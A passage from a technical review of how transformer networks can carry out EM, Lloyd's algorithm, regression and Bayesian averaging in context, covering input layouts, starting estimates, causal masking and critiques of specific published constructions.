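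Chen and colleagues' construction needs only two layers per iteration and a bounded number of heads, because it uses attention scores to rank the centres without computing distances. Its error bound grows only polynomially with the dimension. But its layout puts a tag and a copy of one component's centre into every token.

The copies are not essential. *Transformer Circuits Can Realize Clustering Algorithms* (Clarkson, Horesh and colleagues, 2025) gives each centre its own token, with a tag that numbers it. Data tokens attend to the centres and receive the tag of the nearest one. The centre tokens then attend to the data tokens with a matching tag and receive their mean. The computation is exact in the limit where the softmax puts all its weight on the highest score. With scores multiplied by 10,000, ten layers reproduced ten iterations of Lloyd's algorithm on 10,000 points.

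| | Start supplied in the input | What identifies the components | Cost of one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Centres and a label for every point | Position vectors | $3 + 3K$ layers |
| Chen and colleagues | Centres, their squared lengths and mixture weights | A tag in every token | 2 layers |
| Clarkson and colleagues | Centres | A tag in every centre token | 1 layer, with two rounds of attention |

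The input of He and colleagues would also support a short iteration. Data tokens could attend directly to the first $K$ tokens, using the position vectors as tags and a large bonus in the attention score to exclude all other tokens. An MLP would compute the squared lengths. The difference between $3+3K$ layers and two therefore comes mostly from how the layers compute, and only partly from what the layout provides.

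### How much the starting point settles

All three constructions receive an initial estimate, and finding a good one is the main difficulty in estimating a mixture. Jin and colleagues proved that the likelihood at a bad local maximum can be arbitrarily worse than at the best solution. One can therefore argue that the token layout supplies the hard part of the solution and the layers only refine it.

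The conditions in the theorems support this argument. Chen and colleagues require each starting centre to lie within $R/16$ of the true one, where $R$ is the smallest separation between true centres. Any data point within $7R/16$ of its true centre is then closer to the correct starting centre than to any other. For two equal clusters at the smallest permitted separation, $7R/16$ is about 47 standard deviations, so comparing each point with the starting centres once would sort practically all the points correctly. He and colleagues prove that their transformer can reach the lowest possible rate of wrong labels, but they also assume the start from spectral clustering.

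In experiments by Clarkson and colleagues, choosing better starting centres helped Lloyd's algorithm about as much as replacing it with a trained version of their transformer did. They used 320 problems with ten clusters in 32 dimensions and measured the logarithm of the summed squared distances to the nearest centres. Lloyd's algorithm averaged 5.25 from random starts and below 5.0 from k-means++ starts. The trained transformer reached about 5.0 from random starts.

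EM and Lloyd's algorithm take starting values as input, so a network that receives them and then performs the correct steps does run the algorithm. However, the construction doesn't show how a transformer could estimate a mixture from the data alone. For that, earlier layers would have to compute the starting values.

One attention layer can compute a random start by copying the first $K$ data points into the centre slots, provided position vectors mark their tokens. On the four-point example this gives starting centres of −2 and −1, and one EM iteration moves them to about −1.39 and 0.86. Because the data are independent draws, this is the usual random initialisation, which almost always fails on the mixtures that Jin and colleagues constructed when the number of components is large.

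*Learning Spectral Methods by Transformers* (He, Cao and colleagues, 2025) constructs a ReLU-attention network that labels the points of two equally likely clusters without starting centres. The network computes the covariance matrix of the data and repeatedly multiplies a vector by it, rescaling the vector each time. The vector turns towards the direction in which the data vary most, which for a large sample is the line through the two centres. The network then subtracts the mean from each point and labels the point by which side of the mean it falls on along this line. With $\tau$ multiplications, this takes $2\tau + 7$ layers. In one dimension, only the subtraction and labelling matter. The four points minus their mean are −2.25, −1.25, 0.75 and 2.75, and the signs give the two groups.

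This input also supplies rows of an identity matrix and a random unit vector to start the multiplications. But neither depends on the data, so they contain no information about the clusters, and fixed position encodings could provide them. The random vector works as long as it is not nearly perpendicular to the direction sought. The labels could then initialise an EM stack, although the combined network would have ReLU attention in its lower layers and softmax attention in its upper layers.

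With more than two clusters, a sign is no longer enough to identify the cluster. The same paper constructs a network that finds the top $K$ directions in $2\tau + 4K + 1$ layers, but a further step must still cluster the projected points, and that step needs its own initialisation. He and colleagues leave removing the initialisation from their theory to future work.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

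Deleting the constant 1, the tags and the starting centres from Chen and colleagues' input, one at a time, shows what each does.

Without the constant, the query can no longer bring a centre's squared length into the score, which becomes $x^\top\mu_k + \log \pi_k$. Too many points are then assigned to centres far from zero. If equally weighted centres lie at 1 and 10, a point at 2 has scores of 2 and 20 (up to a shared constant) and is assigned to the farther centre. The MLPs also lose the offsets of their ReLUs. Both problems are easy to fix with different weight matrices, which could use the sum of a tag's coordinates as the constant, since each tag has exactly one coordinate equal to 1.

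Removing the tags stops the algorithm. The E-step layer has no values to write as responsibilities. In the M-step layer, the query for the centres becomes zero, so each token attends equally to all the data. In the four-point example, both centres then equal the overall mean of 0.25.

Other networks may depend less on tags. Clarkson and colleagues trained a version of their transformer without the $K$ tag coordinates. It averaged about 5.35 on the measure above, slightly worse than Lloyd's 5.25. Each centre has its own token, so the centres can still be distinguished by their values. The data tokens also store their cluster labels in the deleted coordinates, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the tags.

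Without the starting centres, the four-point example ends at the same place for a different reason. If the centres and their squared lengths are set to zero and the rest of the input is unchanged, the layers still perform every EM step correctly, but EM cannot separate two centres that start out equal.

### Trained networks that receive only the data

He and colleagues also trained small transformers to cluster, with every input row removed except the data. Most of these networks had three layers, two heads and tokens of 64 coordinates. They trained for 300 steps on problems with known labels, under a loss that ignores how the clusters are numbered. He and colleagues report that performance followed the trend their theory predicts, and they take this as evidence that the extra rows can be removed.

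The results show that a trained network can cluster without them, but not that the construction can, because these networks are too small to contain it. With four clusters, the construction needs 15 layers for a single iteration, so a three-layer network cannot run it.

Another experiment compared networks of 3 to 20 layers with one to six iterations of Lloyd's algorithm, on six clusters in ten dimensions. For these problems, the construction needs 21 layers per iteration, one more than the deepest network had. It also needs 97 coordinates per token to hold the data, the extra rows and the six copies, but the tokens had only 64. The theory guarantees optimal labels for clusters that are far apart compared with their spread, but the centres here could be as little as 1 apart, with standard deviations between about 4.5 and 5.5.

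The layer count rules out this construction, but not Lloyd's algorithm or EM in general. At two layers per iteration, a three-layer network could run one iteration and a 20-layer network could run ten, or fewer if some layers are needed to find a starting point. He and colleagues scored only the final labels, so their experiments don't show whether any layer computes intermediate centres or assignments.

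## What masking allows and forbids

Both the regression and the EM constructions depend on which tokens can attend to which others. Regression needs only a small restriction, to keep the query from counting as an example. A language model's causal mask is much more restrictive, and the two-layer EM network fails under it.

### Keeping the query out of the data

With the earlier examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query at $x = 3$ and $\eta/n = 0.05$, the second layer computes the wrong update if attention reads the query token like any other. The first layer is still correct, because the query's label slot holds 0 and contributes nothing. After that layer the slot holds −1.5, the prediction with its sign flipped, and the second layer uses this number as a residual. The residuals times the inputs then add up to $1.5 \times 1 + 3 \times 2 - 1.5 \times 3 = 3$ instead of 7.5. The weight rises from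 0.5 to 0.65 instead of 0.875, and the prediction is 1.95 instead of 2.625.

Adding layers does not fix this, because the unmasked network runs exact gradient descent on three examples, including the false one, (3, 0). The least-squares weight for these three is 10/14, so the prediction settles near 2.14 instead of the correct 6. The false example matters less in a long prompt, where it is one of many.

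Ahn and colleagues prevent the error with a mask matrix. If $Z$ is the token matrix with the query in its last column, their layer computes

$$Z \leftarrow Z + \frac{1}{n}\, P Z M \,(Z^\top Q Z), \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} I_n & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $Z$ by $M$ sets the query's column to zero before the layer computes the values. The query still receives the weighted sum, but its label slot contributes nothing to any token's update, including its own. The examples' label slots therefore never depend on the query's label slot, and any number placed in the query's label slot at the start is added unchanged to that slot's final value.

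If the query comes last, a causal mask stops the examples from reading it but still lets the query read itself. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023) point out in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* that this self-reading alone contaminates the prediction of a network with several layers. In the example above, the examples' slots are still correct when the second layer reads them, so the wrong value of 1.95 comes from the query reading itself.

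### Two-layer EM under a causal mask

Suppose that a causal mask applies to the EM construction of Chen and colleagues on the four-point example, with starting centres −1 and 1.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data point | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tag | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Responsibility of component 2, no mask | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.998 |
| Responsibility of component 2, causal mask | 0 | 0.119 | 0.787 | 0.998 |
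| New centre, no mask | −1.370 | 1.845 | −1.370 | 1.845 |
| New centre, causal mask | −2 | −1 | −1.274 | 1.923 |

Token 1 attends only to itself, so it has access to one copy of centre 1 and none of centre 2, and its point is assigned entirely to component 1. Token 3 attends to two copies of centre 1 and one of centre 2, which lowers its responsibility for component 2 to $e/(2e^{-1} + e) = 0.787$. Tokens 2 and 4 attend to equal numbers of copies of the two centres, so their responsibilities are correct.

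In the M-step layer, each token averages only the points up to its own. (The table gives no weight to a point with zero responsibility, which requires the MLP to output a large negative number for the logarithm of that responsibility.) The two copies of centre 1 now differ, as do the two copies of centre 2, which are −1 and 1.923. From the next E-step on, the tokens compare the data with four different centres.

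The numbers of copies are unequal only because of the layout. If each starting centre had one token of its own before the data, every data token could read each centre exactly once. The first E-step would then be correct at every data token, because a responsibility under the starting parameters depends only on those parameters and the point itself. The M-step would still be wrong at every token except the last.

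### Why the responsibilities cannot stay with the data

Under a causal mask, the state of token $i$ after any number of layers depends only on input tokens $1, \dots, i$. This is true of the input, and each layer preserves it, because attention combines only the states of tokens up to $i$, none of which depends on a later token, and the MLP acts on each token separately. In full-data EM, however, every responsibility from the second iteration on depends on all the data, because it is computed from centres that do.

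In the second iteration, EM gives the third point a responsibility of 0.922 for component 2. If the last point were 30 instead of 3, the first iteration would move centre 2 to about 15.2, and this responsibility would drop to practically zero. The third token has the same input in both cases, so with any fixed weights its state is also the same, and it cannot hold both values.

A causal transformer therefore cannot run full-data EM with each responsibility stored beside its data point. For the same reason, it cannot run the regression construction of von Oswald and colleagues, in which the label slots hold residuals under weights fitted to all the examples.

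Masking limits where the network can store intermediate results, but it does not determine what the last token can compute. The last token can read all the data. For a fixed number of points, a wide enough token could hold the whole data set, and its MLPs could carry out the remaining computation. There are also ways to avoid storing so much in one token.

### A separate estimate for each prefix

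One option is to let every token keep an estimate based on the data up to its own position. Ding and colleagues worked out what happens when the regression construction runs under a causal mask without other changes. Token $j$ then has its own weight vector $w_j$, which each layer updates by

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i \le j} (y_i - w_i^\top x_i)\, x_i .$$

This looks like gradient descent on the first $j$ examples, but the error on example $i$ is computed with $w_i$ instead of $w_j$. The slot of token $i$ holds the residual under the estimate for its own, shorter prefix, and later tokens have to use that residual.

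As the number of layers grows, all these residuals go to zero for a suitable step size, so each $w_j$ ends up fitting example $j$ exactly. Ding and colleagues prove that the limits satisfy

$$w_{j+1} = w_j - \frac{w_j^\top x_{j+1} - y_{j+1}}{|x_{j+1}|^2}\, x_{j+1} .$$

This is online gradient descent, which takes one step per example in a single pass. Its step size does not shrink as examples accumulate, so the latest example always has its full effect. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), the least-squares weight is 1.6, but the causal network's final weight tends to 1.5, which fits only the second example. If the order is reversed, it tends to 2.

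When the labels contain no noise, each of these steps moves the weights closer to the true weights or leaves the distance unchanged, so longer prompts help, but slowly. On noise-free problems with 16-dimensional inputs and 40 examples, the squared error on new queries stayed above 0.1 in the causal version, while it kept falling from layer to layer when the examples could attend to one another. Even with unlimited layers, the causal version needed more than 100 examples to bring the error below 0.01. With noisy labels, the weights would never settle, because each step also fits the noise in the newest label.

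Ding and colleagues found a similar gap in trained softmax transformers with 24 layers. On linear regression, the error was 0.016 with a causal mask and 0.0025 with a prefix mask, which lets every example attend to every other. They also pretrained versions of T5, Google's language model, with each mask. At the largest of three sizes, the prefix version scored 39.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and the causal version scored 30.5 per cent. These comparisons show that the mask affects performance, but they don't show which algorithm either model runs.

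### Keeping the estimate in the last token

The residual construction fails under a causal mask because it stores the quantities it updates in the data tokens. The ReLU construction of Bai and colleagues stores the weights $w$ in the attending token and reads only the original $x_i$ and $y_i$ from the others. With a causal mask, its last token still computes the gradient over all the examples at every layer, apart from a constant in the step size. Each earlier token does the same for the examples in its own prefix.

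What makes this possible is that the last token receives a sum in which each term depends only on one data token and on the reader. Softmax attention lacks this property because its denominator ties the terms together. Ahn and colleagues analyse a single ReLU layer of this pointwise kind, whose query token receives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (b^\top z_i)\, \max(x_i^\top A x, 0),$$

where $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ is an example's token and $x$ is the query's input. For standard normal inputs and true weights, the best choice is again a multiple of the identity for $A$, with $b$ picking out the label. With many examples the step size is about twice that of linear attention, which makes up for the half of the terms that the ReLU discards.

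The same layout can carry EM. With two clusters, the responsibility of the second is

$$w_2(x) = \sigma\big(x^\top(\mu_2 - \mu_1) + c\big), \qquad c = \log\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1} - \frac{|\mu_2|^2 - |\mu_1|^2}{2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the function from logistic regression. If the last token holds $\mu_2 - \mu_1$ and $c$, its inner product with the key $(x_i, 1)$ is the argument of $\sigma$, and a sum of ReLU heads again approximates the function itself. With $x_i$ as the value, the heads add up the points weighted by their responsibilities. With 1 as the value, they add up the responsibilities.

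An MLP at the last token divides the first sum by the second to get the new centre, then prepares the next query. The causal mask does not interfere, because no data token has to change. With more than two clusters, the heads must approximate a function of several scores, which requires more heads.

A single pointwise layer cannot combine pieces of evidence that bear on one another. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained causal transformers on sequences from a process with three hidden states. After the attention step, the tokens held approximately the prior probability of each state plus a separate correction for each symbol seen so far, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies evidence.

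Suppose the state never changed, and each symbol on its own would raise one state's probability from 1/3 to 0.6. Adding the increases from three symbols to 1/3 would give 1.13, which is too large to be a probability. The correct value is 0.93. In the trained networks, the MLP after the attention step brought the result close to the correct probabilities. In the EM layout, data points interact through the last token's estimate, which changes from layer to layer.

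### Appending new tokens

Centre tokens placed after the data can average over every point, but the data tokens cannot attend to the new centres. One remedy is to repeat the data after the centres, so that the copies can compute the next responsibilities, and then to add new tokens for the next centres. Each further iteration by softmax attention then requires another copy of the data set.

Repetition also helps language models with ordinary text. *Lost in the Prompt Order* reports experiments on multiple-choice questions about a passage. When the answer options come before the passage, a causal mask prevents their tokens from attending to it.

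*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) found that repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by an average of 8.2 per cent. When the passage came first, blocking the options from attending to it lowered accuracy by an average of 26.8 per cent. A model that generates text appends its own tokens, which gives it room for further iterations.

### A causal construction with hidden lags

Some estimation problems suit a causal mask from the start. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion study one, the mixture in which a hidden choice links each symbol of a sequence $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to one of the $m$ before it. Nature draws a lag $g$ with probability $\pi_g$, and then draws the new symbol from the row of a table $P$ that belongs to the symbol $g$ places back. The chance of seeing $y_i$ is therefore

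$$\sum_{g=1}^{m} \pi_g\, P(y_{i-g}, y_i).$$

Every sequence has its own lag probabilities, while the table stays fixed in the network's weights.

The construction has three single-head layers and no MLPs. Each layer appends its output to the token instead of adding it, so nothing needs erasing, but the tokens grow from $q$ coordinates to $8q + 6m$, where $q$ is the number of symbols in the alphabet. Attention scores and values can both include a term that depends on the distance between two tokens.

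**Layer 1** computes responsibilities. Token $i$ gives token $j$ the score

$$\log P(y_j, y_i) + \begin{cases} +\delta & \text{if } 1 \le i - j \le m, \\ -\delta & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For large $\delta$, the distance term acts as a second mask inside the causal one. It confines attention to the $m$ preceding symbols and excludes the token itself. The softmax then gives the symbol at lag $g$ the weight

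$$w_g(i) = \frac{P(y_{i-g}, y_i)}{\sum_{h=1}^{m} P(y_{i-h}, y_i)},$$

which is the responsibility of lag $g$ when all lags are equally likely beforehand. The value of a token at lag $g$ includes a vector with a 1 in position $g$, so the head writes all $m$ responsibilities into separate coordinates.

In **layer 2**, the last token attends equally to positions $m+1$ to $n$, which have a full set of lags, and receives the mean responsibility $\bar{w}_g$ of each lag. The distance table that excludes the first $m$ positions works for only one sequence length.

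**Layer 3** turns the averages into a prediction. The last token attends to the $m$ most recent symbols, itself included, and gives the symbol that will be at lag $g$ from the next position the score $\beta \bar{w}_g$. The softmax weights are the new estimates of the lag probabilities,

$$\hat{\pi}_g = \frac{\exp(\beta \bar{w}_g)}{\sum_{h} \exp(\beta \bar{w}_h)} .$$

The head mixes the recent symbols in these proportions, and the output matrix applies the table to the mixture, which gives $\sum_g \hat{\pi}_g P(y_{n+1-g}, \cdot)$ as the prediction for $y_{n+1}$. The paper's formula has $y_{n-g}$ instead and predicts $y_n$, but the constructed layers already use $y_n$ as data.

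The result is exact only as $\delta$ goes to infinity, but this hardly matters in practice. D'Angelo and Flammarion use $\delta = 100$, which makes the weights on unwanted tokens smaller by a factor of about $e^{-200}$.

### An EM update followed by a softmax

The M-step sets the new mixture weights to the mean responsibilities, so the first two layers compute one complete EM update of the lag probabilities, starting from equal probabilities. The causal mask does not interfere, because when the lag probabilities are equal, each responsibility depends only on a symbol and its predecessors.

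The third layer turns this into a different update. Mirror descent on probabilities, in its usual form, multiplies each one by the exponential of its gradient and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$\pi_g \leftarrow \frac{\pi_g \exp(\eta\, \partial \ell / \partial \pi_g)}{\sum_h \pi_h \exp(\eta\, \partial \ell / \partial \pi_h)} .$$

With equal lag probabilities, the gradient is $m(n-m)\bar{w}_g$, so layer 3 takes exactly this step with $\beta = \eta m(n-m)$. EM multiplies $\pi_g$ by the gradient itself, divided by $n-m$. Both updates favour the lags with large gradients, one exponentially and the other in proportion. (The result of Kunstner and colleagues that EM is itself a form of mirror descent uses a different penalty.)

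If an MLP took the logarithm of $\bar{w}_g$ before layer 3, the softmax would return $\bar{w}_g$ and the network would predict with the EM estimate. The network instead feeds the averages directly into the softmax, so it takes a mirror descent step.

This example uses an alphabet of A and B, lags of 1 and 2, and a table in which the symbol at the chosen lag repeats with probability 0.8. In the sequence A, A, B, A, B, both lags point to an A for the third symbol, so each has a responsibility of 0.5. The fourth and fifth symbols match the symbol two places back and differ from the one before, so lag 2 has a responsibility of 0.8 for each. Its mean responsibility over the three symbols is $(0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.7$.

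| Estimator | Probability of lag 2 | Predicted probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|
| One EM step | 0.700 | 0.620 |
| Two EM steps | 0.836 | 0.701 |
| EM run to convergence | 1 | 0.800 |
| One mirror descent step, $\eta = 1/3$ | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| Bayes-optimal | 0.679 | 0.607 |

### How close one step comes to the optimum

The Bayes-optimal predictor in the last row averages over all possible lag probabilities, each weighted by how well it explains the sequence. The prior is uniform, which matches how D'Angelo and Flammarion generate their data. They prove that when the data carry little evidence, one mirror descent step with $\eta = 1/(m+1)$ moves the estimate away from equal probabilities in the same direction and by the same amount as the Bayes-optimal estimate, to first order. The proof replaces the log-likelihood with its linear approximation at equal probabilities.

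In the example, more iterations make the prediction worse. EM converges to the most likely lag probabilities, and with only five symbols, these put all the probability on lag 2. Stopping early avoids this overconfidence.

For long sequences the first-order argument fails, because the gradient grows with $n$. D'Angelo and Flammarion show that a stable step size must shrink as $1/n$, which keeps $\beta$ constant. This supports the form of the construction but does not determine a good value of $\beta$, which they chose by a search.

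A single step also has a bias that longer sequences don't remove. Suppose lag 2 is always the true one in the two-symbol example. Half the time both lags point to the same symbol and the responsibility is 0.5. Otherwise it averages 0.68, so the mean tends to 0.59 rather than 1 as the sequence grows. A large $\beta$ can push the estimate closer to 1, but it would also exaggerate the differences in sequences where both lags occur.

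A few more steps reduce the gap considerably, but D'Angelo and Flammarion leave an explicit construction for several steps to future work. A second step needs responsibilities under the updated lag probabilities, which depend on the whole sequence, so the earlier tokens cannot store them. The last token can compute them, however, from what layer 1 has already written. The responsibility of lag $g$ under any probabilities $\pi$ is

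$$\frac{\pi_g\, w_g(i)}{\sum_h \pi_h\, w_h(i)},$$

where the $w_g(i)$ are the original responsibilities. If the last token holds $\pi$, pointwise ReLU attention can approximate the sum of these terms over $i$, as in the two-cluster case. In the example this would produce the second EM estimate, 0.836, without changing any earlier token. The price is a departure from softmax attention and an approximation error in each step.

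### Bayesian model averaging without iteration

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) constructs a causal transformer for a related problem that needs no iteration. The prompt contains $L$ example sequences and the beginning of a new one. Every position $h$ has a hidden parent, which is an earlier position. The parent's symbol determines the distribution of the symbol at $h$ through a known table $P$. All sequences in a prompt share the same parents, but the parents change from prompt to prompt.

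If all earlier positions are equally likely to be the parent beforehand, Bayes' rule gives position $h'$ the probability

$$\frac{\exp\big(\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log P(x^l_{h'}, x^l_h)\big)}{\sum_{h'' < h} \exp\big(\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log P(x^l_{h''}, x^l_h)\big)},$$

where $x^l_h$ is the symbol at position $h$ of example $l$. This is a softmax over the candidates. Weighting each candidate's prediction by its probability is called Bayesian model averaging.

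The construction takes two layers. The first has one head per example, and head $l$ copies the symbol at position $h$ of example $l$ into the token at position $h$ of the new sequence. Each of these tokens then holds every symbol that has appeared at its position. In the second layer, the score of a candidate parent is the sum of $\log P$ over the $L$ pairs of copies, and the attention weights are the probabilities in the formula. These weights are exact in the limit where each copying head attends to a single token.

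Suppose the table repeats the parent's symbol with probability 0.8, as before, and there are three examples. One candidate's symbol matches the symbol at $h$ in all three, and the other's matches in one. Their likelihoods are $0.8^3 = 0.512$ and $0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.032$, so the first candidate gets 94 per cent of the attention.

The causal mask hides nothing useful here, because all the evidence about a position comes before it in the prompt. No iteration is necessary, because each position has a short list of possible parents and the same choice holds for all the examples. In the lag model, a new lag is drawn at every position, and the exact posterior is a sum over all sequences of lags. With three lags and 100 positions, there are $3^{100}$ sequences, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, so a network has to approximate the sum. The parent model instead requires a larger network, with the number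 of heads in the first layer and the width of the tokens both growing in proportion to the number of examples.

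## EM with gradient steps, partly labelled data and generated tokens

In the Gaussian mixture and the lag model, the M-step was an average, which attention computes directly. In many other mixture models, the M-step is itself an optimisation problem. A transformer can replace it with a series of gradient steps, but this requires extra layers.

### When the M-step is not an average

In a mixture of linear regressions, each example $(x_i, y_i)$ follows one of $K$ linear rules, $y_i = x_i^\top \beta_k$ plus noise, and the choice of rule is hidden. The M-step fits each rule by least squares, with the responsibilities $w_k(i)$ as weights:

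$$\beta_k \leftarrow \Big(\sum_i w_k(i)\, x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_i w_k(i)\, y_i x_i .$$

The second factor is a sum over tokens, which suits attention. The first is the inverse of a matrix that changes with the responsibilities, so the network cannot store it in its weights. If each component were a logistic regression, there would be no closed-form solution.

Gradient EM avoids the inverse by taking $T$ gradient steps on the weighted loss instead of solving the M-step exactly. The algorithm has an outer loop over EM iterations and an inner loop over the gradient steps. Each inner step is a sum over examples, so an attention layer can perform it with the sum-of-ReLUs technique of Bai and colleagues.

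### Two regressions with opposite signs

Jin, Balasubramanian and Lai (2024), in *Provable In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions using Transformers*, construct such a network for two equally likely rules with coefficients $\beta$ and $-\beta$. (This is a different Jin from the one who studied local maxima.) The inputs are standard normal, and the noise has a known standard deviation $\vartheta$. The E-step computes the probability that an example follows the rule with the plus sign:

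$$w_\beta(x, y) = \frac{\exp\big(-(y - x^\top\beta)^2/2\vartheta^2\big)}{\exp\big(-(y - x^\top\beta)^2/2\vartheta^2\big) + \exp\big(-(y + x^\top\beta)^2/2\vartheta^2\big)} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{2\, y\, x^\top \beta}{\vartheta^2}\right).$$

With $w_i$ for the weight of example $i$ under the current estimate, the M-step minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big( w_i\, (y_i - x_i^\top \beta')^2 + (1 - w_i)\,(y_i + x_i^\top\beta')^2 \Big).$$

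Expanding the squares shows that this equals the average of $(x_i^\top\beta' - \tilde y_i)^2$ plus a constant, where $\tilde y_i = (2w_i - 1)\,y_i$. The M-step is therefore ordinary least squares with corrected labels. The corrected label is $y_i$ when the E-step gives $w_i = 1$, $-y_i$ when it gives $w_i = 0$, and zero when it gives $w_i = 1/2$.

For the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, with $\vartheta = 1$ and a starting estimate of 0.5, the weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and both corrected labels are 1.523. An exact M-step moves the estimate to 1.523, and the next iteration moves it to 1.991. Least squares on the original labels gives 0.

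With an inner step size of 0.5, the estimate goes from 0.5 to 1.012, 1.267 and 1.395, which is 87.5 per cent of the way to the exact M-step. For large samples, Jin and colleagues show that the same pattern holds in general. With step size $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the inner loop produces

$$(1-\alpha)^T \beta + \big(1 - (1-\alpha)^T\big)\,\beta_{\text{EM}},$$

where $\beta_{\text{EM}}$ is the exact EM update. More inner steps bring each iteration closer to EM but take more layers.

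### The inner loop in layers

Every token holds its example, the current estimate $\beta$ and the example's weight $w_i$. An M-step takes $T$ attention layers with four ReLU heads each, followed by one layer that writes a prediction into the query's label slot.

The published heads do not quite work. The proof writes the derivative of the loss as a sum of four ReLUs whose coefficients contain $w_i$ and so differ between examples, but a head multiplies every input $x_j$ by the same constant. Storing the corrected label $\tilde y_j$ in each token solves this, because the two heads that Bai and colleagues use for the squared loss then compute each step exactly. The published heads of the prediction layer add $x_i^\top\beta$ to the label slots of the examples as well as the query. This would spoil the labels for the next iteration, but the network needs that layer only once, at the end.

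Chen and colleagues also object that the proof assumes ReLU attention but relies, for the E-step, on a lemma that assumes softmax attention. The lemma comes from *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (Pathak, Sen and colleagues, 2024), whose construction has the true coefficients built in. Jin, Balasubramanian and Lai revised their paper in February 2025 and renamed it *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions*. They still specify ReLU attention, which they call a technical convenience, and still compute the weights with a softmax operation.

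This mismatch can be repaired for two components. Since every token holds the same $\beta$, two ReLU heads can write $x_i^\top\beta$ into token $i$. An MLP can then approximately multiply this value by $y_i$, apply the logistic function and compute the corrected label. The formal definition of the network would have to add MLPs, and the error analysis would have to account for their approximation error.

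Both versions of the paper state a theorem for more than two components, although Chen and colleagues also describe the construction as limited to two. In the first version, the printed formula for the responsibilities with more than two components multiplies the likelihoods of all $n$ examples together, so every example has the same responsibilities and the M-step fits every component to the pooled data. The correct formula for an example's responsibilities uses only that example's likelihood.

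### What the guarantees cover

The difficulty of the two-component problem depends on the signal-to-noise ratio $\eta = |\beta|/\vartheta$. Jin and colleagues put the boundary between high and low $\eta$ at about $(d/n)^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the inputs. The table omits constants and most logarithmic factors.

| | High signal-to-noise ratio | Low signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
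| Error in the estimate of $\beta$ | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | $(d/n)^{1/4}$ |
| Attention layers | $T \log(n/d)$ | $T\sqrt{n/d}\,\log\log(n/d)$ |

Going from 100 to 10,000 examples per dimension doubles the first layer count and multiplies the second by more than 14. The first count is also optimistic when the noise exceeds the signal, because it leaves out that halving the error in the proof then takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ iterations.

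The first version presents its main result as a bound on the prediction for the query. A new label is equally likely to be $x^\top\beta$ or $-x^\top\beta$, so the best prediction under squared error is always zero. The constructed network averages the two rules and outputs exactly zero, which a network could also do while ignoring the prompt. The informative result is therefore the estimate of $\beta$ in the second-to-last layer, and the revision states its two-component theorem in terms of that estimate.

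When the signal is weak, even the estimate gives little information about $\beta$. The norm of $\beta$ is then, by definition, at most about $\vartheta(d/n)^{1/4}$, so an estimate of zero already satisfies the error bound. The proof shows only that the norms of the iterates become small.

The estimate is accurate when the signal is strong, but the proof requires a starting vector that is at least 0.9 times as long as the true $\beta$, and the cosine of the angle between the two must be at least 0.95. In 32 dimensions, a random direction meets the cosine condition less than once in a trillion tries. The input layout leaves the coordinates for $\beta$ blank, and if EM starts at zero, it stays there because all the corrected labels are zero.

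The theorem for $K$ components has a different weakness. It bounds the distance between the network's prediction and $x^\top \sum_k \pi_k\beta_k$, the prediction of the average rule. Least squares on the pooled examples estimates the same average, also with an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. A network that never separates the components could therefore satisfy a bound of the same order.

### Trained networks compared with EM

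Jin and colleagues also trained transformers with four attention layers on mixtures of 2, 3, 5 and 20 regressions in 32 dimensions, at signal-to-noise ratios of 1, 5 and 10. They averaged each result over 20 runs. The error fell with longer prompts and rose with more noise or more components. In the abstract of the first version, they say that transformers outperform EM. In the revision, they plot EM's error beside the transformer's and say only that transformers "potentially" outperform it.

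This comparison does not show that the networks run a better version of EM. Jin and colleagues drew the regression coefficients once and kept them fixed, so a network can store them in its weights during training, whereas EM has to estimate them from each prompt. The trained networks are also too shallow to implement the construction. Even with $T = 1$, an M-step takes two layers, and the proof lists five further operations for the E-step.

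One of the paper's two results on training bounds how much worse a trained transformer does on new prompts than the best network of its size. The bound scales as $L/\sqrt{B}$ for $L$ layers and $B$ training prompts, so doubling the depth requires four times as many prompts to keep the same bound.

The other result, added in the revision, gives the weights that a single linear attention layer converges to when the coefficients average to zero. The formula is correct if all examples in a prompt share one coefficient vector. In the mixture, each example draws its own, so past examples give no information about the sign or choice of the next example's vector. The best such layer therefore predicts zero, which contradicts the formula.

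### Labelled points as a starting estimate

A few labelled examples can provide the starting point that these constructions lack. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers*, study prompts with $N$ labelled and $M$ unlabelled points from $C$ equally likely Gaussian clusters, with noise of the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The network has to find the cluster means and then label the unlabelled points.

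Their network iterates by generating tokens, often called a chain of thought. The prompt ends with $C$ tokens, one per class, each holding a tag $e_i$ and a blank estimate of the mean. One forward pass computes new means, and the model appends them to the prompt as $C$ further tokens. The next pass takes the longer prompt as input, so generated tokens take the place of additional layers.

The mean of class $i$ changes from pass $t$ to the next by

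$$\mu_i^{(t+1)} = \mu_i^{(t)} + \frac{\eta_t}{M} \sum_{j \in U} p_{ij}^{(t)}\, \big(x_j - \mu_i^{(t)}\big) + s_i^{(t)} ,$$

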